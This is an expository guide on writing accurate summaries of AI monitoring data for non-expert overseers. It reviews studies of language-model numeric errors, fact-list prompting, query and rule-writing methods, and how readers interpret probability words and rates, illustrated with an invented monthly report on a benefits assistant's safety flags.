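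Two of the benchmark's measures assess numbers. The numeric fidelity score, from 0 to 1, measures whether the numbers in the human caption, excluding dates, appear in the model's text and how accurate they are. Including the numbers counts for 70% of the score, because Zhou and colleagues consider a missing figure worse than a small rounding difference. The other measure checks the statistics in the model's text, such as the mean, and accepts those within 5% of the true value. It does not penalize omitted statistics.

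*How accurately models described time series in CaTS-Bench*

| Model | Numeric fidelity | Means correct | Maximums correct | Minimums correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.739 | 92.1% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.757 | 89.4% | 99.1% | 98.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.669 | 84.2% | 98.3% | 98.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.745 | 81.6% | 98.4% | 97.3% |
| QwenVL | 0.544 | 49.6% | 78.8% | 60.1% |

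A model can find a maximum by picking one number from the list, but a mean requires arithmetic, and all five models did worse on means. Most of what an overseer needs, such as rates and changes, also requires arithmetic. Newer models probably calculate better. Five per cent is also a generous tolerance for monitoring. If the benefits assistant's true flag rate were 0.31%, which is above the escalation limit, a summary could report 0.295%, which is below it, and still pass.

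Some errors come from reading the wrong entry. In a multiple-choice test that asked models to find the value for a given date in a series of only six numbers, GPT-5.1 got 46.7% right when it received the series as text. Zhou and colleagues had made the test deliberately hard by removing questions that another model could answer, so the score is a poor guide to ordinary use. Adding a chart to the prompt doesn't help much either, since the quality of most models' captions hardly changed when the researchers took the plot away.

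Other studies count the errors in whole texts. In 2024, Kasner and Dušek asked several open models with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to describe data from five sources, including ice hockey results and weather forecasts. Between 76% and 86% of the texts contained at least one factual error. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent repeated the test with later models in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), using GPT-5.1 to count the errors. GPT-4.1 made an average of 0.12 errors per encyclopedic description, 0.37 per hockey report, 0.53 per chart caption, 0.76 per weather forecast and 1.05 per phone description.

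These averages aren't directly comparable with the 2024 percentages, but they can set an upper limit on the share of texts with errors. If texts contain 0.12 errors on average, at most 12% of them can contain any. The limit is 37% for hockey reports, well below the old figures, and 76% for weather forecasts. For phones, the average sets no limit. The improvement is clear for short, simple data but uncertain for the forecasts, which are the closest of the five to monitoring data. Forecasts were also the hardest task overall, and Qwen3 32B, a large open model, made 2.53 errors per forecast.

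Error counts also depend on who does the counting. GPT-5.1 ranked the systems in nearly the same order as human annotators did. But while the annotators largely agreed on which facts were wrong, they agreed much less on which statements were misleading or impossible to check. An overseer who never sees the data is especially vulnerable to these two kinds of error.

A bigger model may help. *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models* (Mahapatra and Garain, 2024) found that larger models are generally more consistent. *Factual Inconsistency in Data-to-Text Generation Scales Exponentially with LLM Size* (Mahapatra, Roy and Garain, 2025) tested which of two curves better describes the relationship between size and inconsistency. An exponential curve can fall as well as rise, so the title doesn't necessarily mean that larger models make more mistakes. If the curve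 does fall, its exponential shape would mean that the benefit of extra size levels off fairly soon. The 2025 paper tested only the Pythia, OPT and BLOOM families from 2022 and 2023, with at most 13 billion parameters. The texts averaged between 14 and 34 words, and automatic metrics did all the scoring, so the paper is weak evidence about a current model that reads a page of monitoring data.

An organisation that can't send its records to an outside company may prefer to train its own small model. Song and colleagues show that the choice of training data is critical. After training on encyclopedic facts alone, Qwen3 1.7B made 16.66 errors per weather forecast, up from 6.10 without any extra training. They then trained it on texts that a larger model had written about the same kinds of data as in the test. After that, it made fewer errors than GPT-4.1 on four of the five tasks, but it still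 made 4.47 errors per weather forecast.

### Giving the model only the fact list

In this method, ordinary software calculates the facts and gives the language model only a list of the results. The model no longer has to do any division, and it cannot use a data field that the list leaves out.

Caut and colleagues describe a four-part prompt for this purpose. It gives the model a role, then questions and answers that explain the subject, then the facts as plain template sentences, and finally instructions with examples of good answers. For the benefits assistant, a reader template (a stored set of instructions for one kind of reader) could supply the role, which would be to write for the agency's board. One question might be "What does a rise in the flag rate mean?", and its answer would be that either the assistant or the detector may have changed.

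The method should improve faithfulness, the degree to which the data support everything a text says. The best evidence comes from *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026). A program predicted stock returns from 30 characteristics, such as recent price changes, and a language model had to explain how the importance of each characteristic changed over six months. The researchers gave the model more and more ready-made results and automatically checked its claims against the data.

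*Accuracy of Qwen3 32B with different amounts of prior calculation*

| What the model received | Claims that match the evidence | Trends correct | Comparisons correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw monthly figures | 69.6% | 34.0% | 52.5% |
| Also computed changes and trends | 90.3% | 99.0% | 57.3% |
| Also computed comparisons | 99.6% | 93.1% | 100% |

The middle row is the most useful for anyone compiling a fact list. Once the model had the trends, it reported them almost perfectly, but it still made many mistakes about which characteristic had overtaken which, so it needed to be given those comparisons too. The apparent drop in trend accuracy in the last row seems to come mainly from the scoring, since a second model could tell the correct direction from 399 of 400 texts.

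These percentages apply to a list of claims that the model produced alongside its prose, so they exclude errors that appeared only in the prose. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception to the improvement, becoming less accurate as it received more facts. However, the scoring software could read fewer than half of its outputs, and Kim and colleagues left it out of their main comparison.

Two other studies give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Caut and colleagues found unsupported claims in 50% of texts when the model worked from raw statistics and 18% when it worked from template sentences. But the same model wrote and judged the texts, and 26 human raters saw no difference in faithfulness between the two versions. Zhou and colleagues found that 49 of 50 model-written captions were accurate when the model had background information and precomputed statistics, compared with 5 of 50 when it had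 neither. They removed the background and the statistics together, so the separate effects are unknown.

Using a language model is cheap. Xu and colleagues turned questionnaire scores into template sentences, had one model reword them and had three others screen the results, for the equivalent of about $0.00015 per sample. A monthly board report would cost 15 cents even at a thousand times that price. The main expense is the calculation described in the previous section, which the organisation should do anyway.

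A model given correct facts can still combine them incorrectly. In the example Caut and colleagues use to illustrate their method, the template sentences rate the footballer Harry Kane as below average in assists and average in key passes, but the finished text mentions his "below-average assist and key pass numbers". Models may also fill gaps in the data with unsupported claims. When Kim and colleagues supplied no history, the model still made claims about trends in about 16% of cases. A fact list should therefore include an entry such as "no October figure" instead of leaving the comparison out.

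### Letting the model query the data

Monitoring products increasingly include an assistant that retrieves figures itself. When the user asks a question, the model uses a description of the database to write a query, which is an instruction to select or count records. The software runs the query and returns the result, and the model may write more queries before it answers. Each question takes several model calls, and someone must decide which data the assistant may access, since conversation logs can contain private information.

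A database calculates reliably, so most arithmetic errors disappear. Zhou and colleagues tested a simple, related method in which a version of QwenVL wrote a Python program that produced the whole caption. About 90% of the programs ran on the first attempt, and 98.5% of the means in the captions were correct, compared with 49.6% for the QwenVL model in the table above. Part of that gain may be due to model size, because the program-writing model had 32 billion parameters and the other had 7 billion.

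The programs were worse than GPT-4o at including what people had thought worth mentioning, with a numeric fidelity score of 0.637 against 0.739. This is a weakness in coverage, the degree to which a text includes the facts its reader needs. A monitoring assistant has the same problem if it chooses which data to look up. Without the must-report list, it may never retrieve the non-English flag rate.

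A query can also run without errors and answer the wrong question. Suppose the assistant looks up the average number of conversations per day in November, when an outage left four days with no rows in the database. Dividing the 500,000 conversations by 30 gives about 16,700 per day, but the true average over the 26 logged days is about 19,200. The result doesn't show the model that any days are missing. A board member won't notice the mistake, although an engineer who reads the query might.

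The model may also write a slightly different query each month, which makes it hard to compare reports over time. A "flag rate" that excludes abandoned conversations in one report and includes them in the next can rise or fall just because the definition changed. The organisation can prevent this by saving each query once someone has approved it and running the same one every month, but it is then starting to build a fixed set of rules.

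### Letting the model write the rules

A language model can also write the whole reporting program, which then runs without the model. Warczyński and colleagues tried this with Llama 3 70B on a standard set of short factual records, such as a person's place and year of birth, each with a description written by people. For each new kind of record, the model wrote Python code to turn the data into the description. The researchers' software ran the code and accepted it if the output was within five single-character edits of the human-written description. If not, the model received the error and tried again. After several failures, the software skipped that example.

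Training took just under seven hours on two graphics processors. It produced 3,408 rules, plus about 110,000 from artificial examples that made almost no difference to measured quality. The finished program wrote all the test descriptions in three seconds on one ordinary processor, while Llama took 6,360 seconds on a graphics processor to write them directly.

Experts then checked 75 outputs from each system for errors. They found serious hallucinations in 13% of the texts generated by rules, 7% of those from Llama and 33% of those from BART, an older model trained for the task. The gap between the rules and Llama is roughly ten texts against five, which could easily be chance. The rules are clearly easier to repair, though. A programmer corrected five faulty examples in an average of three minutes each, and such corrections are permanent, whereas a better prompt only makes a language model's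 error less likely.

The method needs examples that resemble future data, because the program cannot write proper rules for types of data it has never seen. If the benefits assistant started to accept photographs of documents, the report would need new rules. A rule that works for one month may also fail in the next. For example, code that reproduces a good November summary might contain the word "rose" as fixed text, and would still print "rose" in December if the rate fell. Before using such a program, a team should test it on invented records in which rates fall, stay the same or are missing. Llama 3 dates from 2024, and current models write much better code, so their rules would probably contain fewer mistakes, but somebody would still have to read them.

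### Faithful text and connected text

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that improving accuracy may weaken interpretation. Claude Opus 5 rated 400 narratives written from computed facts and comparisons. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for staying within the evidence but only 2.03 for synthesis, which means combining several facts into one coherent interpretation. The researchers suspect that tying a model closely to its evidence limits how freely it can connect facts.

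This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Nobody rated narratives written from raw numbers for synthesis, so those might have scored 2 as well. The scores vary so little that nearly every narrative must have received exactly 2, which may reflect the rating scale as much as the texts. The prompt also required a reference for every factual claim, which alone could make prose read like a list.

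The invented record shows why the two goals can conflict. A template would produce something like this:

> The overall flag rate was 0.25%, up from 0.20% in October. The escalation limit is 0.30%. The flag rate for English conversations was 0.19%, compared with 0.20% in October. The flag rate for non-English conversations was 0.75%, up from 0.20% in October. The detector did not scan about 77,000 conversations. The latest detector test was in August and used an earlier version.

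A model that received the same facts might write:

> The detector flagged more conversations in November, and the increase came entirely from conversations in languages other than English. Their flag rate rose from 0.20% to 0.75%, while the English rate hardly changed. The overall rate of 0.25% is still below the 0.30% limit, but it excludes about 77,000 conversations that the detector did not scan. The assistant may be giving worse answers in these languages, or the detector, which has changed since its last test in August, may be flagging them incorrectly.

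The second version gets its first sentence wrong, and that is the sentence that helps the reader most. The model confused the number of flags with the flag *rate*. Only the increase in the rate came entirely from other languages. The number of flags rose by 450, and 155 of these were on English conversations, because there were more English conversations. Most board members would probably still prefer this version, because it explains how the facts are connected and offers two possible reasons for the rise. A board member who sees only the summary cannot notice the error.

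The template avoids this error by leaving readers to connect the facts themselves. But a non-expert overseer may not know that an outdated detector test casts doubt on a flag rate, so they could misread a summary even if every statement in it is true.

A better solution is to calculate the connection and add it to the fact list: "The whole increase in the overall flag rate comes from non-English conversations." The model can then repeat it instead of inferring it. Computed comparisons had this effect in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Calculating connections takes more work, and somebody has to anticipate which ones will matter. When nobody has, a plain list of facts is usually safer than a fluent explanation, because readers can ask what the facts mean but have no reason to question the explanation.

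The benefits assistant's reports could sensibly use templates for the must-report facts and have a model write a short introduction from the same list. The reader would get some explanation, with the exact figures directly below it, where the model couldn't change them. For other tasks, the choice depends on how much harm an error could do, how many reports the organisation needs and how much their content varies.

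*Which method suits which task*

| Method | Stakes | Volume | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written templates | High, because people can check every rule in advance | Any number of similar reports | Low: the same kinds of facts each time |
| Model with raw numbers | Low: a first look at data that someone will check | A few reports | High, including unfamiliar tables |
| Model with a fact list | High if someone checks each text before it goes out | From one to many thousands | Medium: known facts in new combinations |
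| Model that runs queries | Low to medium: an engineer's investigation | Individual questions | High: questions that nobody planned for |
| Rules written by a model | Medium, or high after people have reviewed and tested the rules | Very large, or where no model may run on the data | Low to medium: only types of data in the examples |

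## Putting rates, risks and uncertainty into words

Once the fact list is ready, somebody has to choose the words for each figure, and equally accurate wordings can lead a reader to different decisions. These four sentences about the invented record are all true:

- Flags rose by 56% in November.
- The flag rate rose by a quarter.
- The flag rate rose by 5 in 10,000 conversations.
- 99.75% of the scanned conversations raised no flag.

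"Up 56%" sounds like a reason to restrict the assistant, although part of the increase comes from heavier use. It is the right figure for a manager deciding how many reviewers to hire. "By a quarter" adjusts for the growth in use and sounds like a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how common flags are. "By 5 in 10,000" makes the same change sound too small to spend money on. The 99.75% figure sounds like a reason to leave the assistant alone, or even to offer it to more people.

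Psychologists call this a framing effect. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, warns its writers about it in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). The note points out that people react worse to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving, and suggests stating both. For the flags, stating both sides is not quite enough, because "no flag" sounds like "safe", but the detector missed 20 of the 100 unsafe cases that staff planted in August.

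A fair version for the board would be:

> The detector flagged 25 of every 10,000 conversations in November, up from 20 in October. The whole increase in this rate came from conversations in languages other than English, where it rose from 20 to 75 per 10,000. There were 1,250 flags in total.

Readers can see from this that the overall rate rose by a quarter, or by 5 in 10,000, and decide for themselves which figure matters more. If the writer adds that the other 9,975 conversations raised no flag, the next sentence should mention that the detector misses some unsafe conversations.

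### Relative and absolute change

An absolute change is the difference between two values, and a relative change is that difference divided by the starting value. The overall flag rate rose from 0.20% to 0.25%, an absolute change of 0.05 percentage points and a relative change of 25%. Research on medical risks has generally found that people are more impressed by the relative figure, especially when the risk is small. If severe cases went from one to two, "severe cases doubled" would be correct but would give overseers almost no useful information.

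The absolute change shows how many conversations are affected. An increase of 5 in 10,000 meant 250 more flags in November than October's rate would have produced. The relative change is a better sign that something about the system may have changed. The non-English rate rose by only 55 in 10,000, but it nearly quadrupled in a month, which suggests a specific cause.

Relative changes are also easy to get wrong. A rate that rises from 0.20% to 0.75% is now 375% of its old value but has increased by 275%, and writers often confuse the two figures. Another common mistake is to write "the flag rate rose by 0.05%" when the rise was 0.05 percentage points. Read literally, that sentence describes a rise from 0.20% to 0.2001%. Giving the old and new rates avoids both problems.

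### Natural frequencies and percentages

A natural frequency is a count of cases within a group of a stated size, such as 25 in 10,000. Natural frequencies are particularly useful when a summary has to combine several rates. For example, many readers would find the sentence "The detector catches 80% of unsafe conversations, and 25% of its flags are correct" contradictory, or conclude that a flag is 80% likely to be right. The percentages have different denominators, since the 80% is a share of unsafe conversations and the 25% is a share of flags.

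Natural frequencies express the same facts as counts from one group. Of every 10,000 conversations in November, the detector flagged 25. Reviewers would have confirmed about 6 of these as unsafe, and the other 19 were false alarms. If the detector still catches 80% of unsafe conversations, it missed one or two more. Gerd Gigerenzer and other psychologists have argued since the 1990s that people reason better with counts like these, and experiments with medical test results have largely supported this claim.

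Every rate has to use the same group size. If a summary gives October's rate as 1 in 500 and November's as 1 in 400, a hurried reader may think October's is higher because 500 is the larger number. It should also be clear what the group consists of. Ten thousand conversations come from fewer than ten thousand people, because some people use the assistant repeatedly. Large shares are easier to read as percentages, such as "13% of conversations" rather than "1,300 in 10,000".

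### Verbs of change and time phrases

Verbs such as "rose", "climbed" and "surged" suggest how large or fast a change was, but people disagree about which verb fits a given change. Some of the best evidence comes from SumTime, the University of Aberdeen project that produced the oil-rig forecasts described in the previous section. Reiter and Sripada (2002), in *Human Variation and Lexical Choice*, asked two gas-turbine experts to describe 38 short stretches of sensor data. The two experts never described a stretch identically. Often the difference was harmless, as when one wrote "rise" and the other "increase". But they also disagreed about what an "oscillation" is. Both applied the word to six stretches, and one applied it to two more.

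In a second paper, *Learning the Meaning and Usage of Time Phrases*, the same researchers collected 1,119 forecasts by five meteorologists and matched phrases about the wind with the computer predictions they had used. The researchers tried to find out when each forecaster described a drop in wind speed as "decreasing" and when as "easing". In the rules that fitted best, two forecasters never used "decreasing", while two others tended to reserve it for drops of around 9 or 10 knots. These thresholds are rough, because the rules were wrong 25% of the time, compared with 33% for always guessing "easing".

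The disagreement about time phrases was clearer. One forecaster used "by evening" to mean midnight in 80 of 91 cases. Two others mostly meant 18:00, in 30 of 37 and 27 of 34 cases. All of them used "by midday" in much the same way. The matching put about 86% of the phrases with an obvious meaning at the right time, and errors on that scale could hardly produce such a large difference.

Readers on the rigs received forecasts from all five people. This could be dangerous, as Reiter explains in *Choosing Words to Clearly Describe Data*, published on the website of Arria, a company that sells text-generation software. If a forecaster expects heavy winds at 18:00 and writes "by evening", a crew who take that to mean midnight may plan to unload a supply boat at 21:00. The researchers recommended phrases that nearly everyone reads the same way, such as "by midnight". According to Reiter, readers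 often preferred the program's forecasts to human ones, partly because the wording was more consistent. He helped develop the program, so this is not independent evidence.

Reiter and Sripada suggest that people who read many texts from one system may learn what its words mean, if it always uses them the same way. An engineer who reads a daily report could do this, but a director who reads four reports a year probably won't, so the text should include the figure or date along with the word. The researchers call this redundancy. A reader who misunderstands "rose sharply" can still see the size of the change from the figures next to it.

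For the benefits assistant, a simple rule would allow "rose" or "fell" only when a difference exceeds two standard errors, as it does for the overall and non-English flag rates. Summaries are better without "surged", "soared" and "spiked", which add alarm but no information beyond "from 20 to 75 in 10,000". As with the must-report list, somebody should set the thresholds before seeing the month's data.

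### Vague quantifiers

Readers have to guess what number a writer means by "few", "many", "rare" or "most". In November, 1,250 conversations raised a flag. A writer could truthfully call that "many", or call it "few" because it was only 0.25% of all conversations. "Most flags were false alarms" is also true, but "most" could mean anything from 51% to 99%, and the share in the November sample was 75%.

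Even experts interpret vague phrases differently. In a survey of intelligence analysts and policy staff published by the CIA, 19% took "next few years" to mean two to three years, 30% two to four and 34% two to five. Everyday verbs can be as vague. Reiter and Sripada asked 21 academics and postgraduate students at their university whether various people "know Java", a programming language. Everyone agreed about the complete beginner and the expert, but when asked about someone who could write only simple, self-contained programs, 13 said yes and the others said no or were unsure. In a monitoring report, "resolved" is similarly ambiguous if one team uses it for a closed ticket and another for a repaired fault.

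Writers use "stable" both when a figure has barely changed and when there is too little data to tell whether it has changed, but only the first use is justified. The English flag rate was 20 in 10,000 in October and about 19 in November, and the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 2.5 to a rise of about 1.4. Any real change was therefore small, so "stable" is accurate. For the share of flags that reviewers confirmed, the samples were too small to rule out either no change or a rise of up to 13 points, so it would be wrong to call it "stable" or "rising". "No clear change" is better, and "25%, against 20% in October, a difference that could be chance" is better still.

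An organisation can turn this into a rule by choosing a margin for each measure and calling the figure stable if the whole interval is within that margin. The English rate counts as stable with a margin of 3 in 10,000, while the confirmed share would need a margin of at least 13 points.

### Fixed scales for probability words

Most facts in a monitoring summary are counts or rates, which need no probability words. Such words are useful for judgements, such as whether the new version of the detector caused the rise in non-English flags. Writers have long tried to standardise these words. *Words of Estimative Probability*, a CIA essay from the 1960s, describes a briefer who says "almost certainly" to show that the case is 90% certain and not 100%.

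The IPCC and the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) now have widely used scales. Mastrandrea and colleagues set out the IPCC's scale in their guidance, and ODNI's is in its directive *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as ICD 203.

*What the same words mean on two official scales*

| Term | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain (IPCC), almost certain (ICD 203) | 99–100% | 95–99% |
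| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not (IPCC), roughly even chance (ICD 203) | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely (IPCC), almost no chance (ICD 203) | 0–1% | 1–5% |

The IPCC's ranges overlap, so an event with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely". The ranges in ICD 203, the American intelligence standard, meet only at their endpoints. An 85% probability is "likely" on the IPCC scale but "very likely" under ICD 203, and a 40% probability is "about as likely as not" on the IPCC scale but "unlikely" under ICD 203. Readers can't tell which range a summary means by these words unless it names the scale.

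Both documents separate the probability of an event from confidence in the evidence. ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because "we have high confidence that a breach is unlikely" is easy to misread. The IPCC also rules out using "about as likely as not" to express ignorance. In the benefits assistant's case, the record does not show whether the assistant or the detector caused the rise in non-English flags, but that doesn't make the two explanations equally probable. The summary should state that the cause is unknown and what evidence would settle the question.

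A fixed scale can't entirely control what readers understand. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how people and language models express doubt, cites experiments in which people took the same word to mean a higher probability when the event was common or its consequences were severe. If a summary describes both a slow afternoon and a missed suicide threat as "unlikely", readers may infer two different probabilities.

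### How readers interpret the IPCC's words

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested the IPCC's probability terms on 223 volunteers from a university community, 60% of them students. Each person read 13 sentences, most of them taken directly from an IPCC report, and moved a slider to show what probability they thought the authors meant. They also gave the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant. One group saw only the words, while a second could open the IPCC's conversion table at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range next to each term, either the IPCC's own or a narrower one.

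*Median interpretation of four IPCC terms*

| Term and official range | No numbers in the sentence | Range beside the word |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely (over 90%) | 86% | 90% |
| Likely (over 66%) | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely (under 33%) | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely (under 10%) | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers in the sentence, the typical reader did not distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely". A quarter of all participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Placing the official range next to the word reduced the share of estimates outside that range from 53% to 41%.

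The conversion table alone helped much less. When people could open the table, 13.5% of the ranges they gave were entirely within the official ones, compared with 6.1% without it. A glossary at the back of a board report would therefore probably help little.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes the same pattern in a much larger survey, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people interpreted the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than intended, and adding numbers brought their interpretations closer to the intended meanings. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, most people understood "very likely" as around 70%, and the numbers doubled the rate of correct interpretations for the most extreme terms. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported that only about 40% of people who saw the numbers gave a percentage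 that matched the official definition. Budescu suggested that some participants' own views about the climate may have influenced their answers.

Part of the problem is the IPCC's choice of ranges. Budescu and other researchers derived new ranges from what Americans said the words meant, then tested them on British and Australian answers. About 40% of the answers were consistent with the new ranges and 26% with the IPCC's. ICD 203's ranges are also less extreme than the IPCC's, and they contain three of the four medians in the table's middle column, all but the one for "very unlikely". This is a weak argument for preferring ICD 203 in a report to a board, because the 70% reading of "very likely" in the larger survey is outside both scales' ranges for that phrase.

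### How language models use probability words

If a language model writes the summary, it may add words like "probably" and "unlikely" itself. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to convert 11 probability expressions into numbers from 0 to 100 and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and gave almost the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but they gave higher numbers for most of the others. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among models and 37 among people. Asking a model to explain its answer usually made its answers more consistent but did not remove the upward bias.

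Petridis and colleagues worry that this could falsely reassure people. For example, a model might estimate a risk at 30% and call it "unlikely", which a reader takes to mean 20%. For this to happen, the model has to choose words by the same rule it uses to interpret them. The researchers tested this by giving each model a number, asking for a matching word, and later asking what number that word stood for. On average, GPT-5.5 ended up 4.5 points from the original number and Claude Opus 4.5 was 6.6 points off. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 missed by 15 points and GPT-5.4 nano by almost 27, which is worse than the 25-point average error from always answering 50. Small, cheap models are therefore a poor choice for this kind of wording.

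The study tested words in isolation, with a single set of instructions, so it doesn't show how models use them in a real report. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, studied the words models attached to their own answers. They compiled the values people give to 115 expressions of uncertainty and checked whether GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 used more doubtful words when they were wrong. The words separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test, and worse than chance in the eighth, GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems. As in the other study, the models used "possible" to express less doubt than people do. Both models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

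It is safer if the model doesn't choose the probability words. If an engineer judges the chance that the new detector caused the rise to be 70%, the fact list can include "likely (55–80%)" for the model to copy. If nobody has made a judgement, the model has no basis for writing "probably".

### Null results, gaps and limits

A good summary of the November audit starts with what staff checked: "Staff read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and found no severe case." The reader also needs to know what the sample could have missed. By the rule of three from the section on computing facts, the true rate could be as high as 10 in 10,000. "No severe cases occurred in November" would overstate the result, because staff read only a small sample. "There is no evidence of severe cases" is also poor, because it would be true after a thorough search, a brief one or no search at all.

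"There could be up to 500 severe cases" states that limit correctly, but readers could easily mistake it for an estimate. An alternative is "If 10 or more in every 10,000 conversations were severe, an audit of this size would almost certainly have found one." The probability is 95%, so "almost certainly" fits ICD 203. This version is longer, but it makes clear that 10 in 10,000 is a rate the audit could reliably detect, not a forecast. The summary should add that the audit is much weaker evidence about non-English conversations.

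Missing data need different wording from zeros. "No flags during the outage" sounds like good news, and "a minor data issue" hides the size of the gap. Under ICD 203, analysts should name gaps in their knowledge and explain how these affect their conclusions. The November summary could read: "The detector did not scan about 77,000 conversations (13%) because the logging software failed for four days. The flag rate does not include them." These sentences belong next to the flag rate, since few people will connect a note on the last page with the rate. The missing October entry for unscanned conversations needs its own wording, such as "October's record does not show whether any conversations went unscanned."

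Readers may take a report that the system has not crossed a limit as proof that it is safe. "Flags remained within acceptable limits" contains a judgement that the overseer may not share. The record supports only a narrower statement: "The overall flag rate was 25 in 10,000. The team must escalate at 30." This shows readers that the rate is close to the limit and that another rise of the same size would reach it in December. Two months of data is too little to predict such a rise, but a board may still want to discuss it in advance. The summary should also say that the limit does not apply to individual languages, because the non-English rate of 75 would otherwise look like a breach.

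### Words, numbers or both

People who brief boards may object that non-experts want words and dislike numbers. Budescu partly agrees. He writes that people overwhelmingly prefer to express uncertainty in words, which feel more natural, and that many avoid exact numbers because they can imply false precision. Words also show at a glance whether news is good or bad.

But people who prefer words don't necessarily understand them as the writer meant them. Budescu describes the result as "an illusion of communication", in which both sides believe they agree. Groups that share a professional practice may do better, but a hospital board and a software team don't share one. In the CIA's survey, both analysts and policy staff most often interpreted "unlikely" as 20%. For "probably", the most common interpretation was 75% in one group and 70% in the other.

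Giving a range avoids false precision. In the 2009 experiment, people who saw narrower ranges evidently noticed how precise the information was, because they gave narrower ranges themselves. Theirs were about 11 points wide for "very likely", compared with 23 for people who saw the IPCC's ranges. The benefits assistant's summary can give the number of confirmable flags as "about 310 (240 to 390)", which is more honest than "312.5" or "several hundred".

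There is good evidence that readers come closer to what the writer meant when they see words with numbers than when they see words alone. Neither of Budescu's experiments included a group that saw only numbers, so they don't show that the words are necessary. They also didn't test whether anyone made better decisions. Using both is still the sensible default, since the number limits misunderstanding and the word helps people who would skip the number.

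*Style rules for the benefits assistant's monthly report*

| Situation | Avoid | Write |
|---|---|---|
| A rate has changed | "Flags up 56%" | "25 in 10,000 conversations raised a flag, up from 20 in October" |
| The change is large | "Non-English flags surged" | "The non-English flag rate rose from 20 to 75 in 10,000" |
| The change may be chance | "The confirmed share was stable" | "25%, against 20% in October, a difference that could be chance" |
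| An amount | "Few", "many", "most" | The count and its total: "150 of 200 reviewed flags were false alarms" |
| A time | "Recently" | The month or date: "in August" |
| A judgement | "Possibly", "may well" | A term from ICD 203 with its range: "likely (55–80%)" |
| The cause is unknown | "About as likely as not" | "The record does not show the cause" |
| A search found nothing | "No severe cases" | "None found in 3,000 randomly chosen conversations", with the rate that the audit could have missed |
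| Data are missing | "No flags during the outage" | "Not measured: about 77,000 conversations (13%)" |
| A limit is not crossed | "Within acceptable limits" | "25 in 10,000; the team must escalate at 30. The limit covers the overall rate only" |

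## Adapting one report to different readers

The style rules above suit a board, but a regulator or minister may also need a report on the same month. An organisation can adapt the summary for each kind of reader using stored instructions called reader templates. It keeps every past version of a template so that an auditor can later find out which instructions produced which text.

### What can differ between versions

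Medical writers already adapt reports by hand, because one clinical trial may need separate summaries of the same results for doctors, patients and health insurers. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) describes what each group needs. Doctors want to know about dosing and which patients the trial selected, patients need a plain comparison of risks and benefits, and insurers ask how the treatment compares with others.

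Templates for the benefits assistant could differ in five ways.

*Possible differences between two reader templates*

| | Board | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Selection, beyond the must-report list | Leave out the share of flags that reviewers confirmed, since its change may be chance | Include it, with the sample size |
| Order | Estimated number of unsafe conversations before the detector test | Detector test before the estimate that depends on it |
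| Detail | Rates | Rates with the counts behind them |
| Vocabulary | Explain "flag" in a clause | Use terms as the operator's earlier filings define them |
| Recommended action | Decide whether to pay for a review | None, because the regulator decides independently |

Everything else should be identical in every version, including the values, their ranges, the escalation limit and what it covers, the gaps in the data and every item on the must-report list. If the board's version has "about 310 (240 to 390)", the regulator's should have the same, not "about 300". Rates should also use the same base throughout.

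*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement, which has not been tested. All versions link to the same evidence, and each one identifies its simplifications and gives readers access to the supporting material or to someone who understands it. When a fact changes, somebody reviews every version that uses it. For example, if engineers revised the estimate of 77,000 unscanned conversations, the board and the regulator would both need a correction.

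### A flood-monitoring system with six templates

Larsen, Santilli and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-as-Configuration*, published the design of a system that reports on flooded farmland. Its data come from an AI system, since image-recognition models help decide whether a place is flooded. The process has six steps:

1. Computers on a farm vehicle combine camera images with weather readings and classify each image as 0 (no flood), 1 (some water) or 2 (flooded).
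2. They write a record for each sensor station. It contains an identifier, the location, the time, the image, the temperature, humidity and pressure, how far these differ from their usual daily pattern, the classification and a flood score. A higher score means stronger evidence of flooding.
3. At a base station, an operator selects a general overview or a report for a farmer, an agronomist, a farm manager, a government agency or an insurance company.
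4. The software inserts the records of all stations into the template for that reader. The template gives the model a role, such as an agronomist who advises on soil, and lists the report's sections and priority topics.
5. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, writes the report from this one prompt, without access to earlier reports.
6. The software displays the text and saves a copy with the time. The source record and the template remain available, so an auditor can reconstruct what the model received.

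The language model can read the flood records but cannot change them, so a bad report cannot corrupt the detector's output. A typical report costs less than one cent. Adding a seventh reader requires only a new template, written by someone who knows that reader's field. Experts who reviewed the design suggested adding version stamps to the templates. Any organisation that copies the design should do this, because a date alone doesn't identify the instructions used to write a report.

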